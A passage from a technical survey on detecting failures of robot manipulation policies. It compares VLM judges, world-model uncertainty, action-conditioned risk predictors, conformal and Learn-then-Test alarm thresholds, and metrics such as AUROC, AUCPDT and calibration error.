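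Gemma often identified the doubtful detail in its written reasoning but still gave a verdict of "success". In a recording of a dropped apple, it described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl, although the bowl was empty. Its reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong verdicts and 1,464 for right ones, so a long explanation is not evidence of a reliable verdict.

Navasardyan and colleagues slightly improved a VLM judge's accuracy by cropping its images. A VLM receives four frames from across the recording and the instruction, then draws a rectangle around the region that should show the outcome. A program crops the images from fixed cameras to that rectangle before the judge evaluates them. With Gemini 3 Flash used for both choosing the crop and judging, average balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose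 by 10.7 points on one simulated source but only from 56.7% to 59.1% on assembly, and it fell by 4.5 points on bin picking.

The gain seems to come from removing distractions, because blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping. Enlarging the crop to the original image size removed most of the benefit. A live monitor could not use this step unchanged, since the four frames span the whole recording.

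### Surprise as a failure score

A VLM judge relies on general knowledge of what a completed task looks like, whereas a world model can learn what normally happens next on a particular robot. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on recordings of a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre.

Predicting every pixel of the next image would take a lot of computation, so Ward and colleagues compress each image with the Cosmos Tokenizer, a pretrained NVIDIA network that turns an image into a smaller grid of numbers. The possible values of this grid form the latent space. The world model takes a short history of compressed images, robot states and actions, and predicts the next grid. It has about 570,000 trainable parameters, compared with roughly 10 million for the other learned methods in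 the study.

For each number z_i in the next grid, the model outputs a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i. This gives two possible failure scores, where ẑ_i is the predicted value and n the number of values in the grid:

uncertainty = (1/n) Σ_i σ_i

prediction error = (1/n) Σ_i (z_i − ẑ_i)²

The uncertainty is available before the next image arrives, while the prediction error requires that image. Training encourages the model to give the real next observation a high probability. The usual loss for this purpose is, for a single number,

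(z − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ

The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. If predictions typically miss by 0.2, the model should learn a σ of about 0.2. But Ward and colleagues trained only on normal runs, and the loss doesn't determine σ in situations that never occur in those runs. Tests are needed to show whether σ rises in such situations.

The cable dataset contains 83 normal runs for training and validation, another 14 normal runs, and 9 failures. The runs last from 18 seconds to three minutes, and in most failures the robot drops the cable. A technician controlled the robot remotely, so the study doesn't show how the monitor would work with a learned policy on this task. Ward and colleagues used half of the 14 normal runs to set the threshold and the other half for testing, and averaged the results over 32 random splits.

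| Score | Normal runs not flagged | Failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| World-model prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| logpZO | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Distance to normal images in an autoencoder's latent space | 80.7% | 55.2% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% |
| Distance to clusters of past data | 66.9% | 34.4% |
| Smoothness of motion | 64.7% | 25.3% |
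| Random scores | 55.3% | 25.7% |

The uncertainty score flagged 3.8 points more failures than logpZO, the novelty score from Xu and colleagues. With nine failures, each counts for 11 points, so the difference is about a third of a failure. The same nine failures appeared in all 32 splits. Even if a monitor caught all nine, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would extend down to 66%. The large gap between the uncertainty score and the simpler scores is more convincing.

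In one failed run, the uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable. It returned to normal once the cable was on the floor and out of view, so an operator who looked only at the current score would have missed the drop. The uncertainty also tended to rise when the robot started to grab a cable and then stopped, which did not count as a failure.

Ward and colleagues also tested the score on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. The score generally rose when they changed the block's colour or reduced its friction. They warn that a harmless change, such as a new background colour, could cause a false alarm.

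Their threshold can also become outdated even if the task stays the same. Worn hardware, drifting sensors, a changed environment or different operator behaviour can shift the scores, and the false-alarm rate from calibration may then no longer apply. For example, if a worn joint raises the highest uncertainty in a normal run from 0.20 to 0.25, a monitor with a threshold of 0.24 will start to flag good runs. Ward and colleagues propose recalibrating during long deployments, which would stop these false alarms but could also hide the wear.

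### Scoring an action before the robot executes it

ReAP, by Liu and colleagues, learns from failures as well as successes. Its visual detector turns the current images o_t into a list of 256 numbers, z_t, and a small network h turns that list into a risk. A predictor then estimates how the list will change if the robot executes the next H actions, A_t:

current risk = h(z_t)

ẑ_{t+H} = z_t + Δ(o_t, A_t)

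predicted risk = h(ẑ_{t+H})

Because h stays fixed while the predictor trains, it applies the same standard to observed and predicted scenes.

ReAP's training needs only one success or failure label per rollout. The target risk stays at 0 in a successful rollout and rises steadily from 0 to 1 in a failed one, so training doesn't treat a normal reach at the start of a failed rollout as a failure. When Liu and colleagues set the target to 1 throughout each failed OpenVLA rollout, the visual detector's balanced accuracy fell from 74.4% to 66.9%. Its average alarm came 95% of the way through a failed rollout instead of 45%, counting missed failures as alarms at the end.

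They also checked whether the predictor uses the actions. When they replaced each proposed action chunk with one from another rollout of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76.4% to 66.5%. Retraining it with all actions set to zero gave 60.3%. On π0, prediction horizons of 20 or 30 steps gave slightly worse results than a horizon of 10.

When set to raise an alarm if either its predictor or its visual detector did, ReAP came first in all four simulated tests on a metric that gives more credit for earlier alarms, but in only one on plain balanced accuracy. On OpenVLA, for example, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 80.8% and ReAP's was 77.0%, but FIPER's alarms came much later. At one threshold setting, out of 75 OpenVLA failures, ReAP's predictor caught 17 that its visual detector missed, and the visual detector caught 4 that the predictor missed. Together they also wrongly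 flagged 21 of the 75 successes as failures.

On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 test rollouts per task. The predictor added 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67 milliseconds.

ReAP doesn't read the policy's activations, so Liu and colleagues could move it between policies without retraining. Trained on OpenVLA and tested on π0, it reached 81.8%, compared with 86.5% when trained on π0 itself. Trained on π0 and tested on OpenVLA, it reached 67.6%, compared with 77.0% when trained on OpenVLA itself. On three tasks left out of training, it reached 67.7%, even though Liu and colleagues set its thresholds using successful runs from those tasks.

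*ContactGuard* (2026), by Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, uses action-conditioned prediction just before the gripper makes contact. It predicts the latent state after the planned contact and stops the robot if the estimated probability of failure is too high.

### Long tasks

In a long task, the same image can mean different things at different times. A mug on the table is normal before the grasp but a sign of failure after the robot should have lifted it. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore feeds the whole history of predicted scenes into the failure detector. Its world model is based on V-JEPA 2-AC, which learned from large amounts of video and predicts latent states from images and actions. Each prediction estimates the scene after the proposed action chunk. A transformer combines all the predictions so far into a failure score. Training it requires only one outcome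 label per rollout.

The simulated tests covered LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10), four ManiSkill tasks, including stacking six cubes, and four BEHAVIOR-1K household tasks that also require the robot to drive around. The table compares Foresight with the best baseline on each measure.

| Benchmark | Average steps in a successful run | AUROC, Foresight / best baseline | Balanced accuracy, Foresight / best baseline |
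|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 94% / 88% |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 80% / 77% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 78% / 64% |

Foresight's lead is largest on the longest tasks, but the balanced accuracies are probably too high. For each method, Zhang and colleagues tried several false-alarm targets and reported the one with the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation. AUROC doesn't depend on the false-alarm target, and by that measure Foresight leads by only 0.04 on BEHAVIOR-1K.

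On real robots, Foresight had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.93 with four policies and was best with three of them. How well it transferred between policies depended on the direction. It reached 0.94 when trained on π0.5 and tested on ACT, a smaller imitation-learning policy, but 0.56, close to chance, when trained on ACT and tested on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from a missed grasp, while ACT usually doesn't. A detector trained only on ACT may therefore treat the start of a recovery as a failure.

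A simulated transfer from π0-FAST to OpenVLA gave an AUROC of 0.64 but a balanced accuracy of 90%. No fixed threshold could produce both figures, since a balanced accuracy of 90% requires an AUROC of at least 0.80. The threshold's variation over the rollout must account for the difference, so the score alone is much worse at separating failures from successes than the 90% suggests.

Foresight is also slower than ReAP's predictor. Liu and colleagues cite 184 milliseconds per call on a more powerful graphics processor, not counting the policy's own computation. Zhang and colleagues warn that this delay may rule out fast, reactive tasks.

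### A peg that looks seated

Suppose a robot pushes a peg into a hole, but the peg catches on a burr and stops one millimetre short. The gripper opens, and the peg stands upright in the hole. If a fixed camera covers one metre of the workbench and the monitor reduces the image to 256 pixels across, as Foresight does, one pixel covers almost four millimetres, so the error is about a quarter of a pixel.

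A VLM judge would probably output "success", because the visible evidence supports that answer. Cropping the reduced image would remove the background but wouldn't restore the missing detail, and prompting the model for its confidence wouldn't restore it either. Bedi's vision classifier detected 94% of false insertions, but it used clean simulated images in which it could measure the peg's position.

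A world model trained on good insertions would predict an image of a seated peg, and the actual image would match it almost perfectly even if the gripper had stopped a millimetre too high. Ward and colleagues' model also takes the robot's joint readings, which could reveal the error. But its uncertainty score averages the whole latent grid, so if the uncertainty doubled for 5 of 1,000 equally uncertain values, the score would rise by only 0.5%.

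Scoring the action in advance helps if the peg is visibly misaligned before the push. If the burr is hidden inside the hole, good and bad attempts can have identical images and proposed actions. ReAP's predictor must then give them the same score. If one in ten of these attempts jams, the best the predictor can do is assign each a 10% risk.

A force sensor could separate these cases during the push, because the resistance would rise one millimetre earlier than in a good insertion. Four of the FailBench sources include force or sound recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the detectors only images and instructions, so they did not test how much these signals would help detectors judge assembly tasks.

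## Alarm thresholds and what the conformal guarantee promises

Every monitor described so far produces a score, but the robot also needs a threshold at which to stop. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from successful rollouts alone, with a proven bound on false alarms. The proof is short and shows which situations the bound covers.

### One number per rollout

Suppose an engineer has recorded n successful calibration rollouts of the mug task. Consecutive scores within a rollout depend on each other, so the engineer keeps only the highest score from each rollout:

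M_i = max_t s_{i,t}

A constant threshold δ flags rollout i exactly when M_i > δ. If a new successful rollout is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, its maximum is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 maxima, ignoring ties. Let M_(k) be the k-th smallest calibration maximum. For a target false-alarm rate α, the engineer sets

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

δ = M_(k)

The new rollout triggers a false alarm only if its maximum ranks above k, and the probability of that is

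1 − k/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 50 rollouts and a 5% target, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to k = 49. The threshold is the 49th smallest maximum, and the probability of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%. This method is called split conformal prediction because it splits the data into one part for training the monitor and another for setting the threshold.

If k is larger than n, no calibration score is high enough, so only an infinite threshold satisfies the bound and the monitor never raises an alarm. A finite threshold therefore requires at least 19 successful rollouts for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. Tests on real robots often have fewer. Agia et al. and Römer et al. both used ten per task, which can support a bound no lower than 1/11, or 9.1%. Agia et al. set a target of 5%. Römer et al. averaged their results over ten targets from 1% to 10%, but ten rollouts support only the 10% target.

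Setting the threshold from one score per rollout, rather than from the scores of single steps, makes a large practical difference. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step scores. With unaltered images, the monitor that warned least had a warning active in fewer than 3% of steps, but still raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per rollout. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 rollouts with unaltered images in their main test. Even so, limiting how many steps are flagged is a poor way to limit how many rollouts are interrupted. If each of 100 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would flag more than 99% of successful rollouts.

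### The rate for one calibration set

The 3.9% is an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts that the engineer might have collected. The engineer has only one set, and its threshold may be too low or too high. If scores are continuous, the share C of successful rollouts that stay at or below the threshold follows a beta distribution:

C ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k) = Beta(49, 2)

This follows from replacing each maximum with its percentile among all possible successful rollouts. The 50 percentiles are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and C is the 49th smallest, with a mean of 0.961 and a standard deviation of 0.027.

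The true false-alarm rate, 1 − C, exceeds the 5% target if at most one of the 50 calibration rollouts comes from the top 5% of successful rollouts. The probability of that is

0.95^50 + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95^49 ≈ 0.28

So about 28% of engineers who follow the procedure correctly get a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the target, and about 3% get a rate above 10%. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 50 maxima instead of the second highest reduces the 28% to 7.7%, and using the highest maximum from 59 rollouts reduces it to below 5%. But a higher threshold also misses more failures.

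### A threshold that varies over the rollout

A constant threshold has to allow for the highest normal score at any stage. If scores normally reach 0.8 during the grasp and 0.4 during the approach, then with a threshold of 0.8, a score of 0.7 during the approach would not trigger an alarm even though it is abnormally high for that stage. Functional conformal prediction avoids this by calibrating on whole score curves, so the threshold can vary over time.

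In the version that Römer and colleagues describe, the engineer divides the calibration rollouts into two groups. The first group provides the mean score μ_t at each step. For each rollout in the second group, the engineer computes the largest deviation from that mean:

R_i = max_t |s_{i,t} − μ_t| / w_t

The scale w_t can be larger at steps where scores normally vary more. The threshold is

δ_t = μ_t + q·w_t

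where q is a high quantile of the deviations R_i. Each rollout again contributes a single number, so choosing q by the rank rule above bounds false alarms over the whole rollout. Dividing the data has a cost, because a 5% target now needs 19 rollouts in the second group alone.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the observation is novel and the actions are uncertain, with three types of threshold. Detection times are fractions of the maximum rollout length.

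| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Functional band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Set separately at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The conformal bound applies to the constant threshold and the band, but not to a threshold set separately at each step. The band caught more failures than the constant threshold but raised slightly more false alarms. Both had false-positive rates more than twice the average target of 5.5%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because about 70% of the test rollouts had changed objects or starting positions. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful rollouts to train their novelty network and to calibrate its threshold, and they note that a rigorous bound requires separate sets. A network usually gives lower scores to the data it trained on, so the overlap tends to make the threshold too low.

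A band can also go wrong when rollouts run at different speeds, because it compares their scores at the same step number instead of the same stage of the task. Suppose the score is 0.8 during the grasp and 0.2 otherwise, and half the calibration rollouts grasp at step 40 and half at step 60. The mean is then 0.5 at both steps, and every rollout deviates from it by 0.3. With w_t = 1, the threshold is 0.3 above the mean, which is 0.8 at steps 40 and 60 and 0.5 elsewhere. If a fast rollout drops the mug at step 60 and its score rises to 0.7, the monitor misses the failure. If a slow but successful rollout grasps at step 70, its score of 0.8 causes a false alarm.

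The bound still holds if later rollouts have the same mix of speeds as the calibration rollouts, because calibration widens the band to cover that mix. The wider band makes the detector less sensitive. If the robot slows down after calibration, for example because of a worn joint, the bound no longer applies. Steps beyond the end of the longest calibration rollout have no mean score, so the designer has to assume how the band continues.

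One remedy is to align rollouts by distance travelled instead of time elapsed. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) do this in *Robot-WATCHDOG* for two of the methods they compare with their own monitor, which tracks object positions and the relations between objects. Their alarm threshold still varies with the time step.

### What the conditions exclude

The guarantee applies to a new successful rollout that is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts. It limits the probability of an alarm at any step to α, averaged over calibration sets.

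Exchangeability requires the new rollout to come from the same mix of tasks, objects and lighting as the calibration rollouts. A new lamp or a camera that drifts slightly every week breaks this condition. Even when the condition holds, the bound applies to the mix as a whole, not to each task. If ten tasks are equally common, a monitor can flag half of the good runs on one task and none on the other nine, and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

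The guarantee also requires the policy to stay the same. Fine-tuning can change how the robot moves, which can change the scores of successful rollouts even if the success rate improves. The old calibration rollouts then no longer represent the robot's current behavior.

Because calibration uses only successes, the bound does not guarantee that the monitor catches any failures. Even a monitor that gives every rollout a random score between 0 and 1 would satisfy the bound. With the 49th-smallest rule, it would flag about 4% of successes on average, as promised, and also about 4% of failures. Agia points out that a guarantee on detection would require calibrating on failed rollouts.

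Combining monitors can also change the bound on the false-alarm rate. If two monitors each have a 5% bound and either one can stop the robot, the combined bound is 10%. If both must raise an alarm, the bound stays at 5%, as Römer and colleagues prove for FIPER. Agia's proof covers STAC but not Sentinel's vision-language model, so Sentinel as a whole has no proven bound on its false-alarm rate.

### Calibrating on demonstrations

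Demonstrations are a convenient source of calibration data because they exist before the policy runs. Rolland and colleagues calibrate on expert demonstrations held out from training. Agia instead collects successful rollouts of the trained policy.

A demonstration and a policy rollout can both succeed and still differ in ways that affect the score. Suppose people reach for the mug in a smooth arc, and the highest score in most demonstrations is about 0.3. The policy reaches it with a few small corrections, and its successful rollouts peak at about 0.4. A threshold of 0.35 would pass nearly all the demonstrations and flag most of the policy's successes. If several people instead demonstrated the task in different styles and the policy always moves the same way, the threshold may be too high and the monitor may miss failures. The engineer can't tell from the demonstrations whether the threshold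 is too low or too high, so checking it requires policy rollouts.

Rolland and colleagues call their false-alarm level approximate for another reason. They use the plain quantile, without the correction for the new rollout. With 20 calibration values and a 10% target, the plain quantile is the 18th smallest value, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 3/21, or 14%. The rank rule selects the 19th, which gives 9.5%.

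Calibrating the threshold without failures made their better monitor a little less accurate. Accuracy here is the correlation between alarms and failures, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance. The correlation was 0.75 on one dataset and 0.72 on the other with the best threshold chosen using the failure labels, and 0.68 and 0.64 with the calibrated threshold. The best competing monitor reached 0.22 and 0.33 after calibration, so the choice of score mattered much more than the choice of threshold.

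### Training a probe on the steps before failure

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses failed rollouts to set bounds on detection as well as false alarms. Its system, VLA-TuG, is a probe with memory that reads a VLA's activations. The language model Gemini labeled the onset of every failure from video, defined as the earliest point at which the decisive mistake becomes apparent. If there was no such mistake, it marked when a person would take over.

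The probe's training data labels every step of a successful rollout as normal and every step of a failed rollout up to the onset as failing. It excludes the steps after the onset. Podolinsky and colleagues reason that those steps would teach the probe what a completed failure looks like, such as a mug already on the floor, rather than what precedes one.

They compared this labelling with three others, using an early-detection score that counts an alarm only if it comes no later than the onset. The score is the area under the curve of early detections against false alarms, up to a 40% false-positive rate, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 100. A detector that flags rollouts at random gets about 20 at best. The table gives results for LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark, on skills absent from the probe's training data.

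| Steps of a failed rollout labelled as failing | Early-detection score |
|---|---|
| All steps up to the onset | 39 |
| All steps of the rollout | 22 |
| Only the last 2.4 seconds before the onset | 26 |
| The last 2.4 seconds and everything after | 17 |

Labelling all steps up to the onset as failing includes normal early steps, as SAFE's labelling does, but it did better than labelling only the final seconds. This is possibly because the robot went for the wrong object in 37% of the LIBERO-X failures, with an average onset of 5.8 seconds, so the evidence may be present almost from the start. The choice of labels mattered less on LIBERO-10, and labelling the whole rollout scored slightly higher for π0.5 on unseen tasks.

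On the unseen LIBERO-X skills, the best learned competitor, a SAFE detector with memory, scored 30. On tasks held out from a real-robot dataset, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and SAFE 25.1, both close to what random alarms could achieve. Moving the marked onsets one second later put SAFE ahead on the real-robot data.

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure. Its top prediction had a balanced accuracy of 20 to 26% on unseen LIBERO-X tasks, where chance is 14%, and 22% on unseen real-robot tasks, where chance is 20%.

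### Testing each threshold against two targets

Podolinsky and colleagues bound both kinds of error with Learn-then-Test, a statistical framework that applies a hypothesis test to each candidate threshold. A threshold passes only if the calibration data give strong evidence that its false-positive rate is at most α and its early-detection rate is at least β.

Let a be the number of alarms among n_s successful calibration rollouts, and m the number of failed rollouts, out of n_f, that had no alarm by the onset. Bin(n, r) stands for the number of hits in n independent trials that each have probability r. The two p-values are

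p₁ = P(Bin(n_s, α) ≤ a)

p₂ = P(Bin(n_f, 1 − β) ≤ m)

Each of the two p-values is the highest probability of getting a result this good if the threshold violates the corresponding target. The threshold passes if the larger p-value is small enough.

Testing many thresholds increases the risk that a bad one passes by luck. Podolinsky and colleagues allow a total risk of 10% and divide it among 40 starting points on a grid of 181 thresholds, which leaves 0.25% for each. From each starting point, the procedure tests one threshold after another and stops at the first that doesn't pass. With probability at least 90% over calibration sets, every threshold that passes meets both targets. Of the thresholds that pass, the monitor uses the one that caught the most calibration failures in time. If none passes, the procedure returns no threshold.

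This standard is much stricter than the conformal one. With 80 successful rollouts and a 15% target, a threshold can pass only if it flags at most 3 of them (3.75%). With a 10% target, it can flag at most 1.

### How often a threshold passed, and what happened on unseen tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues ran the procedure 14 times on LIBERO-X, holding out some tasks each time. Each calibration set had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. For each false-alarm target, they report the highest early-detection target they could certify in at least half of the runs. These early-detection targets are modest, at 35% of failures caught in time for a false-alarm target of 20%, and 65% for a false-alarm target of 50%.

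The table shows how often each method met the false-alarm target on unseen tasks. For Learn-then-Test, the percentages count only the certified runs.

| False-alarm target | Certified runs | Learn-then-Test | Constant conformal threshold | Functional band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 7% | 7% |
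| 30% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Podolinsky and colleagues summarise this as 40 to 86% of certified runs, against 0 to 21% for the baselines. That summary omits the functional band's 29% at the 15% target and the 10% row, where Learn-then-Test certified nothing. At the other targets, Learn-then-Test found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. An engineer at least learns this before deployment, whereas a conformal method with enough successful rollouts always returns a threshold and so gives no such warning. The percentages are rough because six of the runs used only two distinct sets of unseen tasks.

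On familiar tasks, both targets held in every certified run, while the constant conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57 to 71% of runs. Podolinsky and colleagues describe this as a false sense of safety. But the conformal bound applies to the average false-alarm rate over calibration sets, so a method can satisfy it and still miss the target in many individual runs. The averages here were close to the targets, such as 19.2% for a target of 20%.

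Learn-then-Test's advantage on unseen tasks seems to come from choosing higher thresholds. With a 30% target, it produced 15.2% false alarms on familiar tasks and 24.5% on unseen ones. The constant conformal threshold with a 15% target produced 14.2% and 25.8%. Both caught about 51% of failures in time on unseen tasks. The averages cover different numbers of runs, 7 and 14, but they suggest that ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter target could behave similarly. The false-alarm rate rose by well over half on unseen tasks with either method, but Learn-then-Test stayed below its target because its rate on familiar tasks was only about half that target.

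Real robots rarely provide enough data for this procedure. In the real-robot dataset, each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts. Even if none of 14 successful rollouts triggered an alarm, the test could not certify a false-alarm target below about 35%. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore report no certified results on hardware.

### The probability that an alarm is right

With bounds on both error rates, an engineer can also bound the share of alarms that are correct. If π is the share of all rollouts that fail, Bayes' rule gives

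P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

In the LIBERO-X runs, about 58% of rollouts failed. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.35, at least 71% of alarms should be correct. With α = β = 0.15, the bound is 58%, the same as the failure rate, so it guarantees no more than alarms raised at random would achieve. The measured share of correct alarms was higher, at 80 to 93% on familiar tasks, because the chosen thresholds did better than their targets. On unseen tasks, the bound held in 70 to 100% of certified runs.

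The guaranteed share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how often the policy fails. If a better policy failed in only 10% of rollouts and the same two error bounds still held, that share would fall from 71% to 16%. The engineer would also have to estimate the new failure rate and collect calibration rollouts from the new policy to recalibrate the error bounds.

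## How detectors are evaluated

The share of correct alarms measures only one aspect of a detector's performance. An evaluation has to check four things: whether failed rollouts get higher scores than successful ones, whether the chosen threshold works on new rollouts, whether alarms come early enough to act on, and whether predicted failure probabilities match how often rollouts fail. Each needs its own check because a detector can do well on one and badly on the other three.

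The AUROC measures how well a detector's scores rank failed rollouts above successful ones. Some papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is another name for the TPR. This area depends on how often the policy fails. Random scores get an area of about 0.20 if 20 of 100 rollouts fail and about 0.75 if 75 fail, while their AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Precision-recall areas are therefore comparable only between detectors tested on the same rollouts.

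The direct test of a threshold is its TPR and FPR on rollouts not used to set it. Detection timing and predicted probabilities need separate measures.

### Good ranking with a bad threshold

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector from two scores that need neither failed rollouts nor extra action samples. Its results show how much a detector's ranking performance can differ from its performance at a threshold.

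The first score, last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD), measures how unusual the policy's activations are compared with those on its own fine-tuning data. The policy computes one list of activations f_j for each action j in a chunk. A single pass over the fine-tuning data gives a mean μ_j and a covariance matrix Σ_j for each position, and the score is

s = max_j (f_j − μ_j)ᵀ Σ_j⁻¹ (f_j − μ_j)

The covariance matrix scales each departure relative to the activations' normal variation. If one activation usually varies by 0.1 and another, unrelated to it, by 10, a departure of 1 adds 100 to the score for the first and 0.01 for the second. The policies in the study turn random noise into actions, and this noise also affects the activations, so the detector uses the same noise sample every time it computes the score.

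The second score, action chunk consistency (ACC), is a cheaper relative of STAC that compares single chunks instead of batches. For each axis of the gripper's position, it divides the average disagreement by the distance the gripper is about to cover. A disagreement of 2 millimetres counts as 0.5 if the gripper will move 4 millimetres and as 0.02 if it will move 100. With d_t as the average over the three axes, the score is

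s_t = 0.9 s_{t−1} + 0.1 d_t

A single change of plan therefore has little effect, while repeated changes add up. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. It added 1 to 3 milliseconds to predictions that take 77 to 136 milliseconds. Seligmann and colleagues warn that it can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores the instruction.

One evaluation used six real tasks and two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, with roughly 80 rollouts per policy and task. On a task with blocks, LLMD's area under the precision-recall curve for π0.5 was 0.73, where random scores would get about 0.45. But with its calibrated threshold, LLMD caught only 3% of the failures. The threshold was calibrated on 20 successful rollouts with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. With so few rollouts, the conformal rank rule sets the threshold at the highest score reached in any of them, so one unusual success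 can raise it above the scores of nearly all the failures. With a threshold set in the same way, ACC caught 82% of the failures and flagged 14% of the successes.

Publishing both kinds of result also lets a reader check one against the other. VLA-FAIL ran its simulated tests on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with altered scenes. For X-VLA on the ten long tasks, it reports a precision-recall area of 1.00 for STAC, which means that every failure ranks above every success. Any threshold must then give either full precision or full recall. The paper's table of threshold results, however, lists 85% precision and 36% recall for STAC on the same tasks, so the two results can't both describe the same scores.

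### When the alarm comes

The simplest measure of timeliness is the time of the first alarm divided by the length of the episode, averaged over failed rollouts. Römer and colleagues leave missed failures out of this average, while *SAFE* counts each as an alarm at the end of the episode, with a detection time of 1. If a monitor catches half of the failures, each 20% of the way through, its average is 0.20 under the first rule and 0.60 under the second. Leaving out the misses makes a monitor look faster if it misses the failures that take longer to become apparent.

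A monitor that raises an alarm at step zero of every rollout is useless, but under either rule it gets an average detection time of 0, the best possible value.

An evaluation can also check whether the alarm comes before an annotated failure onset. *SAFE* marks when a person would say that the failure had happened or that someone should intervene, and compares these times with the detectors' average detection times. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes by the onset. An alarm at step zero also passes this test, so the result should be reported with a false-positive rate. The result also depends on the rule for marking the onset, since different rules can place the start of a slow slip several seconds apart.

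Seligmann and colleagues combine precision and timing in one measure. For each threshold, the penalized detection time (PDT) is the average time of the first alarm in failed rollouts, on a scale from 0 to 1, with missed failures counted as 1. The evaluator discards every threshold that another one matches or beats on both precision and PDT, sorts the rest by precision P_k, and computes the area under the curve:

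AUCPDT = Σ_{k=2}^{K} (P_k − P_{k−1}) × PDT_k

Lower values are better. Precision ranges from the failure rate, which a monitor gets by raising an alarm on every rollout, to 1. Suppose 20 of 100 rollouts fail and a monitor has four useful thresholds.

| Flagged rollouts | Precision | PDT |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, at step zero | 0.20 | 0 |
| 20 failures and 20 successes | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 16 failures and 4 successes | 0.80 | 0.50 |
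| None | 1 by convention | 1 |

The area is 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.44. A monitor that can only flag every rollout at step zero or flag none has just the first and last rows, so its area is 0.80 × 1 = 0.80, the worst possible value for these rollouts. Flagging everything at step zero therefore no longer gives a good score.

AUCPDT also distinguishes detectors with similar precision-recall areas. On a task with cups, STAC and ACC had precision-recall areas of 0.98 and 0.97 for X-VLA, but ACC had an AUCPDT of 0.28 compared with 0.42 for STAC, so ACC usually raised its alarm earlier. Averaged over the six real tasks with π0.5, combining ACC with LLMD lowered the precision-recall area from 0.83 to 0.77 and left the AUCPDT at 0.31. Seligmann and colleagues still prefer the combination because it is more consistent across tasks.

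AUCPDT doesn't require annotators to mark when each failure began, which saves work and avoids disputes about the onset of slow failures. But it can't show whether an alarm came in time. If a mug breaks 30% of the way through an episode, an alarm at 40% is too late but still improves the score.

### Whether the probabilities are right

Suppose a monitor states a failure probability for each of 100 rollouts at step 50, when all of them are still running. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts the rollouts into bins by stated probability. If bin b contains n_b of the N rollouts, p_b is their mean stated probability and f_b is the share that went on to fail, then

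ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |f_b − p_b|

| Stated probability | Rollouts | Mean stated | Failed | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50 | 0.05 | 8 (16%) | 0.50 × 0.11 = 0.055 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 7 (35%) | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 5 (50%) | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 10 | 0.70 | 6 (60%) | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 10 | 0.95 | 7 (70%) | 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 |

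The ECE is 0.10. This monitor is overconfident at both ends, and more than half of the error comes from the lowest bin, where an operator would see no reason to step in. The mean stated probability of failure is 30%, close to the 33% of rollouts that failed, so comparing only the averages would hide the problem.

A low ECE isn't enough, though. A monitor that gives every one of these rollouts a 33% chance of failure has an ECE of 0, but it can't tell a good run from a bad one. The Brier score penalises this. With y_i equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success,

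Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

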